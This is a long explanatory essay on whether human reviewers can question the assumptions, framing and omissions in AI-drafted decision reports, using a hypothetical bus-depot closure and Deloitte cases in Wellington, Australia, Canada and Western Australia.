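# Human review of AI-drafted decision reports: can reviewers question the assumptions?

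## What does it mean to question the assumptions of an AI-drafted report?

A decision report sets out a problem, some options, the evidence and a recommendation for someone with the power to decide, such as a city council voting on a budget or a minister changing a law. Until recently, officials, analysts or hired consultants wrote these reports, but AI systems that produce text from written instructions now do part of that work, and often most of it. The drafter is the AI system together with whoever instructs it, since the instructions also shape the report. A person, the reviewer, then reads the finished report and approves, amends or rejects it. Some organisations have a second model, the AI reviewer, read the report instead.

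Reviewers can correct a report without questioning it. A checkable error is a fault that a reader can demonstrate from the report itself or from a record, such as a wrong sum or an invented citation. An assumption is a claim that the recommendation depends on but the report does not establish, even if the claim is true. Framing covers how the report states the problem, which options it lists and which measure of success it uses. An omission is something the report should include but doesn't. A reviewer can fix every checkable error and still approve a bad recommendation, because the recommendation may rest on an assumption or on too short a list of options.

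### How common AI drafting is

The most recent figures for consultants come from their British trade body, the Management Consultancies Association. Its release *UK CONSULTANTS FORECAST HIGHER GROWTH* (2026), on a survey of over 1,000 consultants, reports that 77% of firms have built AI into their systems or let employees use AI models, and 76% use AI for research. The release has no figure for drafting, but the association's chief executive, Tamzen Isacsson, told the business magazine Raconteur that around two thirds of firms use AI for "written content generation and automation" and around 69% use it for data analysis. A firm counts the same whether its consultants draft one memo a month with AI or every report they sell. The survey therefore supports the claim that most firms use AI for some of this work, but it doesn't estimate how many of the reports that clients receive began as AI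 drafts.

Governments also draft with AI. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that, at its peak, 5,330 officials used Redbox, an in-house assistant, for tasks such as summarising long documents and drafting briefing notes. The government has since stopped developing Redbox because commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot now offer similar help inside software that departments already use. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, describes a New Zealand trial in which AI wrote first drafts of the explanatory notes to legislation, and a US plan to use Google's Gemini to draft supporting text for federal rules.

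The UK government uses a tool called Consult to sort the public's answers to official consultations into themes. In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, received over 50,000 responses. Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government says the tool sped up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. Policy experts wrote the Commission's report themselves, using the sorted themes, so the case is evidence about the stages before drafting.

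Twenty-two hours of checking across 50,114 responses is about a second and a half each, so the checkers cannot have read them all. The Independent Water Commission (2025) describes comparing the tool's output with that of human reviewers on a sample. It also reports that 48,345 of the responses came through organised campaigns, and that policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. That division seems sensible to me, but it makes the total number of responses a poor guide to how much difficult material the tool handled.

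[Correction to the last sentence above, which I garbled. It should read: "That seems a sensible split, but it makes the headline number a poor guide to how much difficult material the tool handled."]

The government's announcement also reports that Consult's labels agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to match. In *Insights*, an archived list of evaluations by the team that built Consult, reviewers left the tool's suggestions unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses, which is still above 55% but by much less. Use of the tool is still growing. The UK government's digital roadmap counts 38 live consultations across 10 departments, and its *Consult* (2026), a sign-up page for officials, describes a waiting list and a full rollout planned for 2027.

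### From instruction to sign-off

In a fictional but typical case, a city transport authority wants to spend less on its bus depots. An official asks an AI system to work out which depot the city should close and how much that would save. The system gathers budgets, ridership counts and published research, then chooses which figures to use, projects demand and estimates the cost of each closure. It drafts a 40-page package for the city's transport board, recommending that the city close depot A to save $4 million a year. A reviewer reads the package, and the board approves it.

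Before the reviewer opens the document, the official has framed the question as which depot to close, and the system has chosen its figures. She can still reopen either choice, but she has to work backwards from the finished text.

Consult is designed to involve people earlier. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) explains that the tool first proposes a long list of themes, and the policy team adds, edits or removes themes before the tool applies any of them to the full set of responses. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), on a similar tool, concludes that staff time is best spent validating the themes and interpreting the final results, and it makes a formal check of the individual labels optional. *Insights* records that officials in a Scottish trial found theme sign-off "cognitively demanding", but this early work gives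 people a say while the categories can still be changed.

Even an early sign-off leaves the original questions in place. The Independent Water Commission asked people to choose the outcome they cared about most from a list that didn't include who should own the water companies. Of those who answered, 17% chose "other", and the most common theme in their written explanations was nationalisation, which appeared in 19% of the 361 replies. People wrote that list, so framing problems aren't unique to AI, though respondents could at least object to the framing by choosing "other" and explaining why.

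### Four faults in the depot package

The depot package has four faults, and a reader needs something different to find each.

The itemised savings add up to 3.7 million dollars, but the stated total is 4 million. A reader needs the table and a calculator to find the 300,000-dollar discrepancy. If the package contains only the total, she also needs the spreadsheet behind it.

The package also cites a nonexistent study to support its claim that closures in other cities did not make buses less punctual. To check the citation, she needs a library catalogue or a search engine, and she should look in the journal issue where the study ought to be, since a failed web search proves little. This work is more tedious than difficult. Raconteur describes published consultancy reports that contained such citations. Deleting the citation removes the checkable error but leaves the claim about punctuality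 unsupported. If the recommendation depends on that claim, the claim is now a visible assumption.

The savings depend on ridership falling 3% a year for ten years, and the package offers no support for that rate. Compounded, it means a fall of about 26% (0.97^10 ≈ 0.74). At 1% a year, the fall would be under 10%. No record can show today that 3% is wrong, because it is a forecast, so the reader has to notice that someone chose it. She then needs past ridership counts, ideally over many years, and somebody who knows whether earlier falls came from weaker demand or from service cuts. She also needs the calculation, so that she can run it with other rates. If closing the depot stops making sense at 2%, the case for closing it depends on the unsupported 3% rate.

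The last fault is an omission. The package does not mention that the city could keep depot A and share it with another bus operator. No sentence in the 40 pages is wrong as a result, so careful reading will not reveal the omission. The reader needs outside knowledge, such as that another operator is short of parking space or that other cities share depots. Seeing the original instruction would also help, because the official asked only about closures.

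Researchers who test reviewers measure the detection rate, the share of faults known to be in a report that reviewers find. A fault that remains after review is an escaped fault. A reviewer who catches the wrong sum and the invented study has a detection rate of 50%, but the board would still close the depot, with the saving restated as 3.7 million.

### When a reviewer can question an assumption

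A reviewer can question an assumption only if she can see it, can get evidence against it, and has the time and standing to change the decision. Any of these conditions can fail even when the others are met. The 3% assumption may be in a spreadsheet formula that the package doesn't show. It may be visible, but the ridership counts needed to check it may be in a database she can't open. Or she may have a strong case on Friday evening, when the vote is on Monday and nobody has to answer her. US bank supervisors have a related standard called effective challenge, which calls for critics with the competence, incentive and influence to change the outcome.

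The burden of proof arguably lies with the drafter, so the reviewer can meet the test's demand for evidence by sending the package back and asking for the grounds for the 3%, provided that the answer does more than restate the claim. The test does not require her to be right. Ridership may really fall by 3% a year, but the board must be able to weigh a supported objection while it can still act on it.

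Consult's reviewers worked under much easier conditions. In the Incubator for AI's evaluation for the Department for Work and Pensions, 125 people checked Consult's labels on 87,738 responses to consultation questions. Reviewers saw each response and its labels on one screen and could change the labels with tick boxes. They could also report a missing theme by marking "none of the above", which they did for 4.5% of responses in the main phase. In that phase, they left the labels on 73% of responses unchanged, and the median check took 19 seconds. They spent longer on longer responses, which is some evidence that they were reading them. But the evaluators had not planted any labels known to be wrong, so the 73% could reflect good labels, reviewers accepting labels too readily, or both.

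The depot reviewer's position is harder partly because of information asymmetry, which means that the drafter has handled evidence and made choices that the reviewer cannot see. For example, the system may have had ten years of ridership counts but used only the last three.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice and miss problems the system did not flag.

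Anchoring happens when a first figure or draft pulls later judgments toward it. For example, a reviewer who starts from a draft's figure of 4 million dollars may argue it down to 3.5 million, when she would have estimated 2 million without seeing the draft. The Department for Transport's results are consistent with anchoring. On a score where 1 means a perfect match, its tool's labels scored 0.75 against labels that people had assigned without seeing the tool's work, and 0.93 against labels that people had produced by amending the tool's own. The department used different consultation questions for the two exercises, so anchoring may explain only part of the gap, or none of it.

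## Who found the faults in published reports drafted with AI?

In most of the known cases, outsiders found the faults, sometimes within days. These faults were mainly invented citations and wrong sums. Faulty staffing assumptions in a report to Wellington City Council took nine months to come out, and the people who documented them had access to the council's own records.

### Wellington's 330 surplus staff

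In August 2025 Matt Prosser, the new chief executive of Wellington City Council in New Zealand, commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to look for savings. The council released the report, *Future Fit Pōneke*, on 25 November. According to RNZ's *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff than it should* (2025), Deloitte concluded that the council had 330 too many staff, based on the number of full-time employees per 1,000 households. Cutting them would shrink the workforce by 18.5% and save an average of NZ$33.9 million. The work cost NZ$435,000.

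The council workers' union, the Public Service Association (2025), questioned that benchmark the same day. It objected that Wellington provides services that many other councils don't, including social housing, and that 22,000 people come into the city every day for work. Those commuters use the city's services but aren't counted among its households. The union also said Deloitte had warned in the fine print that the assumptions needed validating and that nobody should rely on them for decisions. Prosser said some recommendations conflicted with the community's wishes, and he promised to assess all of them critically.

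People challenged the report's assumptions within hours, and needed only the report itself and some knowledge of the city to do so. But the union couldn't show what the right number was.

RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026) reports that Deloitte had double-counted current employees with vacant roles and used three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a pressure group that campaigns for lower public spending. A paper for a council meeting in late August 2026 identified more faults. Deloitte had costed every employee at a full-time salary regardless of hours, which overstated staff costs by NZ$21.5 million, and had assumed that any role with "project" in the title duplicated another job. The council paper called the assumptions behind the 330 figure "inherently flawed" and put a more accurate figure at 284, before allowing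 for any other assumptions that might be wrong.

This method compares the number of staff per household with that of other councils, so each employee counted twice adds one to the estimated number of surplus staff, unless the same mistake also inflates the other councils' figures.

Some of these faults are errors that anyone with the right records could check. A staff list would reveal the double-counting, and payroll data would show who works part-time. A member of the public had neither and saw only a total. The rule about "project" roles is closer to an assumption, because testing it means finding out what people in those jobs do.

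The correction removed 46 posts, or about 14% of the proposed cut of 330. The remaining 284 appear to be based on the same household benchmark that the union had criticised in November. If that benchmark doesn't suit Wellington, the corrected figure isn't much more useful than the original. The council could use its records to establish how many people it employs, but the number it needs depends partly on which services the city wants.

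Deloitte stands by the report. A spokesperson told reporters that a person must sign off any analysis, findings and conclusions, and that the firm was satisfied its conclusions reflected the work done and its professional judgement. It isn't clear from this whether the reviewer saw the staffing data or only the finished text.

The evidence that AI caused the faults is also weak. Andrew Little, the mayor, said in a radio interview on 1 September 2026 that AI had written "large chunks" of the report, but he didn't say how much or which sections. Deloitte said only that it uses AI-enabled tools "where appropriate" across its work. Human analysts double-count staff too, so the faults don't show whether AI introduced them. The Wellington case is good evidence of how people find faulty assumptions in a finished report, but it gives little indication of how often AI introduces them.

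It is also hard to say what effect the 330 had. In September 2026 the council cut a net 47 jobs across three departments. The Public Service Association's *Wellington City Council job cuts a short-sighted hit to the capital* (2026) attributes the cuts to budget restraints and cites the report as a waste of money that year.

### Invented citations in Australia and Canada

In an earlier and more publicly embarrassing case, Australia's federal Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte's Australian firm A$440,000 to review the IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had put the report on its website by 4 July 2025, the publication date given in City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*.

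Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the faults in Deloitte's report. He noticed that it credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The Australian Financial Review first reported the errors in late August, about seven weeks after the report was published (Fortune, 2025). Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* reports that Rudge found up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. He considered the quotation the most serious because the department relied on the report to explain its legal position.

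Rudge suspected that the book didn't exist because he knew Crawford's work. Anyone could have confirmed this with a search engine, but a reader who didn't know Crawford's work would first have had to pick the book out of a long reference list. Jacobs, in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund*, counts 141 works in the original list and 127 in the corrected one. The corrected report, which the department published in early October, disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

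Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, and the department promised to publish the amount after the repayment. News Wire's *Wellington mayor says large chunks of the $435,000 Deloitte staffing report were...* (2026), an AI-written article, puts the refund at more than A$97,000, citing the trade publication CFO Dive. This unofficial figure would be about 22% of the fee.

It is unclear how the citations got past Deloitte's own reviewers. *Deloitte AI report* (2025), RealKM's repost of an Australian Financial Review article, cites an unnamed source who said an internal investigation had traced the problems to human error. The investigation reached no conclusion about whether anyone had misused AI tools.

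Rudge, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, noticed that Deloitte's corrections replaced single invented references with as many as eight new ones. He inferred that the original claims were never based on any particular source. If he is right, the invented citations made unsupported assumptions look sourced, as the nonexistent study does in the depot package.

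The department kept every recommendation and said the substance of the review was unchanged. But Deloitte had used the model to help check whether the system's code matched the rules it was supposed to apply, and Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations built on an undisclosed, non-expert method. Testing his objection would require the code, the rules and somebody who understands both. The Commonwealth ombudsman had separately reported that hundreds of payment suspensions were unlawful, which is some evidence that Deloitte was broadly right about the system's problems, even though it cited books that don't exist.

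Deloitte's health plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador attributed a paper to Gail Tomblin Murphy, an adjunct professor of nursing at Dalhousie University. She could check the citation from memory, and said the paper "does not exist". A search of the Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy's database failed to find another cited paper. Deloitte Canada told Fortune (2025) that it had used AI to support a small number of citations, not to write the report, and that it stood by its recommendations.

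At least 6 of the 67 references in South Africa's now-withdrawn AI policy were also faulty, as were 26 of the 492 footnotes in a publication by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A reader who checked ten references at random would have had about a 64% chance of finding at least one faulty one in the South African policy and about a 42% chance in ENISA's publication.

### Western Australia's merger report

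A more recent Deloitte report contained wrong sums, bad references and disputed assumptions. The Western Australian government paid the firm in 2025 to cost a merger of the University of Western Australia, Murdoch University and Curtin University (Lucas and Guthrie, 2026, *Magic pudding. Deloitte’s three-way $7B uni merger looks more like a takeover*). The headline finding on 12 October 2026 was that the merger could pay for itself 16 times over (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Western Australia merger ‘could pay for itself 16 times over’*).

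Four days later, critics were attacking the report's assumptions, its "nice round numbers" and its references, according to Times Higher Education's *Merger cost-benefit analysis slated as ‘nonsense’* (2026). Murdoch's vice-chancellor, Andrew Deeks, ridiculed some of the projected benefits. Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) credits "internet sleuths" with finding the errors, and by 22 October the government had told Deloitte to make changes.

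UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which summarises an investigation by the Guardian, gives two of the wrong sums. In a high-cost scenario for merging two of the universities, Deloitte listed costs of A$514 million and A$145 million but printed a total of A$399 million instead of A$659 million. In a low-cost scenario for merging all three, it listed A$396 million and A$116 million but printed A$823 million instead of A$512 million. The first total is too low and the second too high, so the mistakes don't consistently favour the merger.

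The Guardian also found ChatGPT metadata in the web address of one reference, which suggests that somebody copied the link from the chatbot. Deloitte had disclosed in the report that it used generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread.

Readers can find the wrong totals with a calculator, but they would need Deloitte's spreadsheet to tell whether the errors affected the 16-fold return. The errors might be typing mistakes in a table, or they might come from the model that produced that figure. A government spokesperson passed on an assurance that the errors had not affected the modelling or conclusions. Stephen Bartos, a professor at the University of Canberra, thought they were serious enough that the state might need a new report or a full manual review.

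The state government responded more harshly than the federal government had. According to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*, the state suspended Deloitte from most state contracts for three months and demanded that it repay the full A$166,000 fee, which the firm had not yet done. The state also carried on with the merger and plans to examine the report's data alongside new information when it prepares the business case.

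Outsiders again questioned the assumptions almost at once, but the sanctions followed from faults that nobody could defend. Deloitte can defend a projected benefit as professional judgement, as it defended its conclusions in Wellington, but not the claim that A$514 million and A$145 million make A$399 million. A client who wants a refund or correction therefore has good reason to concentrate on the sums and citations, even if the assumptions matter more to the decision.

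### Why the known cases are a poor guide to frequency

A fault reaches the news only if someone outside the drafting team can see the report, notice the fault and prove it well enough for a journalist to publish. Invented citations are much easier to notice and prove than faulty assumptions or omissions. Known cases therefore over-represent errors that are easy to check.

Suppose 100 published reports contain an invented citation and another 100 rest on a faulty assumption. If outsiders expose 30 of the first group and 2 of the second, the news will cover 15 cases of invented citations for every case of a faulty assumption, even though the two faults are equally common. These numbers are made up, and the real imbalance could be larger or smaller. We can't tell from the known cases whether faulty assumptions are rare or far more common than invented citations.

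The way reports get labelled "drafted with AI" adds to the imbalance. An invented citation is also a clue that somebody used a language model, while a bad staffing assumption looks the same whether a person or a model made it. Without the mayor's remark, the Wellington dispute would probably count as an ordinary consultancy dispute.

Publicity and opposition also affect whether faults are found. A union wanted to discredit the Wellington report, and universities facing an unwelcome merger had a strong reason to check the Western Australian one line by line. An internal memo that all its readers like has no opponents to check it. The concentration of cases at Deloitte is similarly hard to interpret. The firm may have weaker checks than its competitors, but journalists and opponents also had a reason to look closely at its work after the Australian refund.

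The known cases are also failures of review. When a reviewer catches an invented study or a double-counted workforce before publication, the drafter corrects it and the public never hears about it. We therefore can't calculate a detection rate from the known cases, because that requires the number of faults reviewers caught as well as the number they missed. Researchers can get both numbers by planting known faults in a draft and asking people to review it.

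## What does a finished report leave out of the reviewer's sight?

Faulty assumptions and omissions are harder to expose than wrong sums, partly because reviewers never see most of the work behind a report. For example, the depot package includes the claim that ridership will fall 3% a year. Suppose that figure began as ticket-machine counts, with gaps for the weeks when machines were out of order. The AI system filled the gaps and fitted a trend, which could plausibly be a fall of anywhere between 1% and 4% a year. The figure was "about 3%" in an early draft, but the final text left out "about". Most of the board will remember only that closing depot A saves $4 million a year.

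Each step made the report easier to use, and no board wants to read ticket-machine data. But once a step leaves out a doubt, nobody at a later step can recover it from the text. In *Organizations*, a classic of organisation theory first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) call this kind of loss "uncertainty absorption". People pass on their inferences but not the evidence behind them. The final reader can decide whether to trust the sender, but has little evidence for judging the inference itself.

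Doubts seem more likely than claims to be lost when information is passed on. In experiments where people listened to a recording and passed on what they had heard, they kept far more of the claim than of any sign of how reliable it was. Later listeners then gave reliable and unreliable claims similar weight. Reliability was less likely to come to mind when people passed the claims on, though they didn't consider it unimportant. The experiments tested people relaying speech, so the result may not apply to an AI system summarising documents.

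Experts sometimes leave out their doubts on purpose. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that some experts feel that spelling out their uncertainty would suggest more precision than they have. Decision-makers then have to guess how strong the evidence is. A board member who reads "3%" could imagine a range of 2.9% to 3.1% or of 0% to 6%, and either would fit the report. Even a printed warning may reach few readers. According to the council workers' union in Wellington, Deloitte's caution that its assumptions needed validating was in the fine print, while its figure of 330 surplus staff made the headlines.

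When an AI drafts the report, some of the loss can happen before anyone reads the draft. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) compares this limit with the limited attention and memory that March and Simon described in people. A system working through years of budgets may have to summarise the early ones and then work from the summaries. If a summary leaves out a caveat, neither the later steps nor the official who gave the instruction will have it.

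### How a short list of options decides the vote

Leaving an option out of a report can do more harm than leaving out a doubt. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled local votes in which one body proposes a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level fixed by law, such as zero or the previous year's budget. The proposer, such as a school superintendent, wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want.

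Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the median voter wants the schools to spend $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is $4 million, rejection leaves her $6 million short of what she wants, so she will accept anything up to $16 million, and the proposer asks for $16 million. If the fallback is zero, she will accept up to $20 million. Romer and Rosenthal prove that, in their model, when the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it further never reduces the budget that passes, because voters will accept a larger budget to avoid a worse fallback. In Oregon, where voters had to approve larger school budgets, the fallback was calculated from each district's spending in 1916, raised by 6% a year, so districts with similar schools could face very different fallbacks.

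The same reasoning applies to the depot. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to the city, closing depot A is worth 1, and sharing it with another operator is worth 5. A board that can only approve or reject the closure compares 1 with 0 and approves. That is the right vote given those two options, but the city misses out on the extra 4 it would have gained from sharing the depot.

Romer and Rosenthal's proposer has a motive, although they note that a superintendent may sincerely believe that more spending is good for the community. The depot drafter can leave out the shared depot without any motive, just by answering the official's question about which depot to close. The city loses the same 4 as if someone had hidden the shared depot deliberately. So a reviewer who looks for signs of bad faith, such as a conflict of interest, won't find this fault.

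The board has one advantage over the voters. It could probably get the shared depot by asking for it, if a member knew it was possible and the rules let the board send the package back. The voters know exactly what they would prefer but can't get it, because only one proposer is allowed.

The board is worse off in another respect. Romer and Rosenthal's proposer has no control over the fallback, but the drafter of a decision report usually describes what will happen if the board does nothing. In the depot package, that description depends on the 3% assumption. If ridership holds up better than that, doing nothing might really be worth 2, and closing the depot would leave the city worse off. The board would still approve the closure, because the report would show closing as worth 1 and doing nothing as worth 0.

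### Can a reviewer find what isn't there?

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that reviewing a text can't reveal its omissions. He works at a New York appellate court and writes about lawyers who draft court documents with AI. A lawyer can check an invented citation or a misquoted source against a legal database. But when the draft omits a binding precedent, "nothing in the output points to what is absent". He thinks the lawyer can find it only by redoing the work that the tool was supposed to do. He concludes that reviewing the output cannot discharge the lawyer's duty "even in principle".

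Most of this argument is sound, and the unmentioned shared depot is consistent with it. The last step is weak, because a reviewer can form an independent idea of what the package should contain without redoing the work.

Williams himself reports a counterexample. A New York judge identified "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem with AI-generated filings, which ignored, for instance, Appellate Division decisions that were binding on the court. The judge could notice the gap because judges know which decisions bind them, and recognising that a familiar case is missing takes much less effort than researching the question afresh. A judge also normally hears from the other side, which has a strong incentive to cite whatever the first brief left out. The transport board receives only one package, and there may be no opposing side to point out what it omits.

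Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, describes the same ability in senior lawyers. He writes that a senior partner reading a junior's memo is valuable for "peripheral vision", which includes seeing the argument missing from the memo. Martin runs a legal-AI company, and his opinion column describes good review from experience without measuring how often partners catch such gaps. Still, his description fits the depot case. A board member who once ran a depot shared by two operators would need a few seconds to ask why that arrangement isn't in the package.

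Even if she succeeded, the board wouldn't know how much else is missing. Williams contrasts AI drafting with an older use of software in litigation, which is to search a fixed set of documents for those relevant to a case. If people know that 100 of the documents are relevant and the software finds 80 of them, its recall is 80%. Nobody can calculate recall for the depot package, because nobody has a complete list of what a city could do with a bus depot.

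Williams goes further and says that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents. That seems too strong, and he himself calls for shared error metrics and benchmarks. Researchers could give a drafter 50 past cases in which experts had agreed on what a good report must include, then count how many of those items appeared in its reports. A reviewer could use the resulting rate to judge how suspicious to be of that drafter on that kind of task, but not to identify what a particular report lacks.

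A standard checklist can also help reviewers notice some omissions. If the transport board requires every closure package to include costs for shared use, leasing and partial closure, a clerk with no knowledge of buses can see when shared use is missing. A drafter could meet the requirement with one dismissive sentence, such as "no other operator is interested", but the reviewer could then see the assumption and ask who had contacted the other operators. The checklist fails when the missing item is specific to the case, such as the coach company next door losing its lease in March, because nobody would have thought to include it in a standard form.

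So Williams is right about a reviewer who knows only what the report says, but much less so about one who knows the subject. It therefore matters how reviewers learn the subject. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) concluded that users can correct most of the faults the study found in AI-written reviews of research, but only if they know the field well enough to notice them. People get that knowledge by reading the literature, which is the work the AI was meant to save them. Martin similarly expects lawyers to gradually lose their peripheral vision if they always start from an AI draft. This prediction will take years to test, because most of today's senior reviewers learned their jobs before these tools existed.

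### Choices that nobody saw the system make

Human analysts also drop doubts and leave out options, but an AI drafter changes who knows about the choices behind a report. Suppose the transport authority's ten years of counts show ridership falling by only 2% in total over the first seven years, then by 3% a year over the last three. The annual fall is 3% if an analyst uses the last three years and about 1.1% if they use all ten. If closing the depot makes sense only when ridership falls by more than 2% a year, the choice of years decides the recommendation.

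Both options are defensible, and there will be many other choices to make, such as whether to count redundancy payments or which year's fuel prices to use. Ten choices with two reasonable options each allow 1,024 (2^10) different analyses of the same data, and the board sees one. A human analyst who picked the last three years would probably remember doing so, but when an AI system picks them, the official who typed the instruction may never learn that there was a choice.

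Lahlou and colleagues found that the choice of sources can change a report's slant. They had a model write a review of research on how food systems change, using papers it had selected from a pool of 280. They then gave the same model the same prompt with papers that the researchers had selected from the pool. The two selections overlapped by only 20%. The first review was mainstream, technocratic and politically neutral, while the second was critical and attentive to who holds power. Nobody had asked for either slant, and refining the prompt made the two reviews differ more.

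Lahlou and colleagues compared a handful of reviews on one topic and judged them by reading rather than measuring. They also chose more work from outside the dominant Western research community than the model did, so it is unsurprising that their version was more critical. Two teams of researchers might also disagree about which papers to include, and the experiment had no second team for comparison. It is therefore weak evidence that AI systems select worse than people do. It is better evidence that the selection of papers can determine a review's conclusion without the prose showing it, which is what matters to a reviewer. Each review looked well written and well informed at first glance, and someone who received only one would have had little reason to suspect that a different one was possible.

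### Leanings that one report can't show

Some of an AI drafter's choices seem to lean consistently in one direction. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked language models to choose a side in seven common business dilemmas. Across very different companies, the models mostly chose making a product distinctive over competing with a standard one, using technology to assist workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. The researchers call this "trendslop", advice that follows management fashion instead of the client's situation.

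Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, reports that the researchers ran 15,000 simulations on seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In many cases, the models' preference persisted when the researchers reworded the question or asked for the pros and cons. Detailed descriptions of the company reduced the preference only modestly, according to a summary in the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*.

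The popular answer may often be correct. Long-term planning could be good advice for most companies, and the dilemmas have no answer key to show how often the models were wrong. The researchers also made the models choose between two options, whereas a consultant could normally recommend a mixture, as ChatGPT sometimes did anyway. Human consultants follow fashions too, and the researchers liken the models to a newly qualified MBA repeating what is popular. But these points don't easily explain why the answers changed so little between very different companies. The advice should have varied more if it depended on the client.

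A reviewer can't detect this kind of leaning from a single report. Suppose using AI to assist workers suits half of all companies, and a model recommends it to 95% of them whatever their circumstances. About half of the clients would get the wrong advice, but each would read a sensible-looking case for a respectable strategy. The pattern shows up only when someone compares many reports, or changes the facts of one case and asks again. (These percentages are invented.)

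The wording can also be slanted. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a study in which 70 people read either original product reviews or chatbot summaries of them. Those who read summaries of positive reviews said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who read the originals. The researchers also found that the models changed the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases.

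Buying headphones is very different from closing a bus depot, and people who say they would buy something often don't. The study also compared the summaries with the full reviews, not with summaries by human writers, so some of the effect may come from shortening a text. That matters for deciding whether AI caused the effect, but less for the reviewer, who gets a summary in either case. For example, a source might report that after depot closures, buses became slightly less punctual in two cities and stayed the same in five, and the package might say that closures "generally preserved punctuality". That sentence is fair, but a board that had read about the two cities might have asked what went wrong there.

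The researchers suggested that one cause is that the models rely too much on the beginning of a text. If they also do this with longer documents, a caveat halfway through an audit is less likely to reach the report than a claim on the audit's first page. As in the depot example, the caveat can be left out without anyone intending it.

### Does the report give the real reasons?

The reasons printed in a report may not make up for these omissions, because a system can produce a plausible reason whether or not it had anything to do with the result. The depot package could explain that it uses three years of counts because the pandemic distorted the earlier ones, but that explanation would also be generated text. The trendslop findings are a reason for caution. Suppose a model tells a luxury hotel to make itself more distinctive because its guests are wealthy. If the model would have given a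 budget hotel the same advice, the guests' wealth probably had little influence on the recommendation.

To test a stated reason, someone has to change the fact it relies on and run the analysis again. If the system still uses only three years of counts when the pandemic didn't affect the earlier ones, its explanation was at best incomplete. People also invent reasons for decisions after making them. The test can mislead, because a good recommendation may have several independent reasons and still hold without one of them. A reviewer can't run the test on a finished document, so she has to take the stated reasons on trust.

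### Why an AI drafter could be easier to inspect

Human staff are hard to inspect too. The analyst who chose the three years may have left, or may not want to admit that the choice was arbitrary. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out that managers must spend considerable resources on monitoring staff. An AI system will answer questions at any hour and rerun the savings calculation at 1% without taking offence. It can also log every file it opens and every calculation it runs, which is closer monitoring than most people would tolerate.

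An AI drafter can start again with no memory of its first answer, which a human analyst can't do. The official could give it the same files in 20 fresh sessions, whereas hiring 20 consultancies for the same test would be impractical. If the AI recommended closing depot A in 12 sessions and depot B in 8, the board would learn that the recommendation depends on choices the package doesn't mention.

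Agreement between the runs would be less informative. All 20 would start from the question of which depot to close, so none might mention sharing one. They would also share any systematic leaning, and the trendslop study found much the same leaning in seven different models. Rerunning is therefore a good way to expose arbitrary choices, but it is unlikely to expose the framing unless somebody changes the question. The trendslop researchers think models can help to generate alternatives and find blind spots. Asking a model what else the city could do with depot A takes almost no effort, but someone has to think of asking.

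Logs have a similar limit. A log is better evidence than an explanation because it records what the system did. A reviewer could learn from it that the system opened ten years of ridership counts and used only three, which is what the reviewer needs to know about the 3%. But if the system never considered a shared depot, the log would contain no mention of one, and the reviewer would have to notice the omission.

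These advantages also depend on access to the original session, the files and the log. The official may have them, while the reviewer has only a 40-page document and a meeting on Monday. She can call the official to ask why the forecast uses only three years of counts, but the official may not know that it does.

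## Why do reviewers accept drafts they could have questioned?

The depot package states that ridership will fall 3% a year, so the reviewer can see the assumption and ask where it came from. If she approves the package without asking, there are four common explanations, and evidence for one often fits another.

A reviewer may trust a figure in an AI-drafted report because a machine produced it, which is automation bias. If so, she would have questioned the same figure from an equally skilled human analyst. Researchers can test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same draft and telling one group that a person wrote it.

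Anchoring works whoever wrote the draft, and the 3% could pull her own estimate toward it even if she rejected that figure. The cleanest tests use a starting number that carries no information. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) describes a 1974 experiment in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People guessed 25% after seeing 10 and 45% after seeing 65.

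A reviewer may also have good reason to defer to the system. If its last 50 forecasts were accurate, accepting the next one is sensible, and she should grow more suspicious once its forecasts start to fail.

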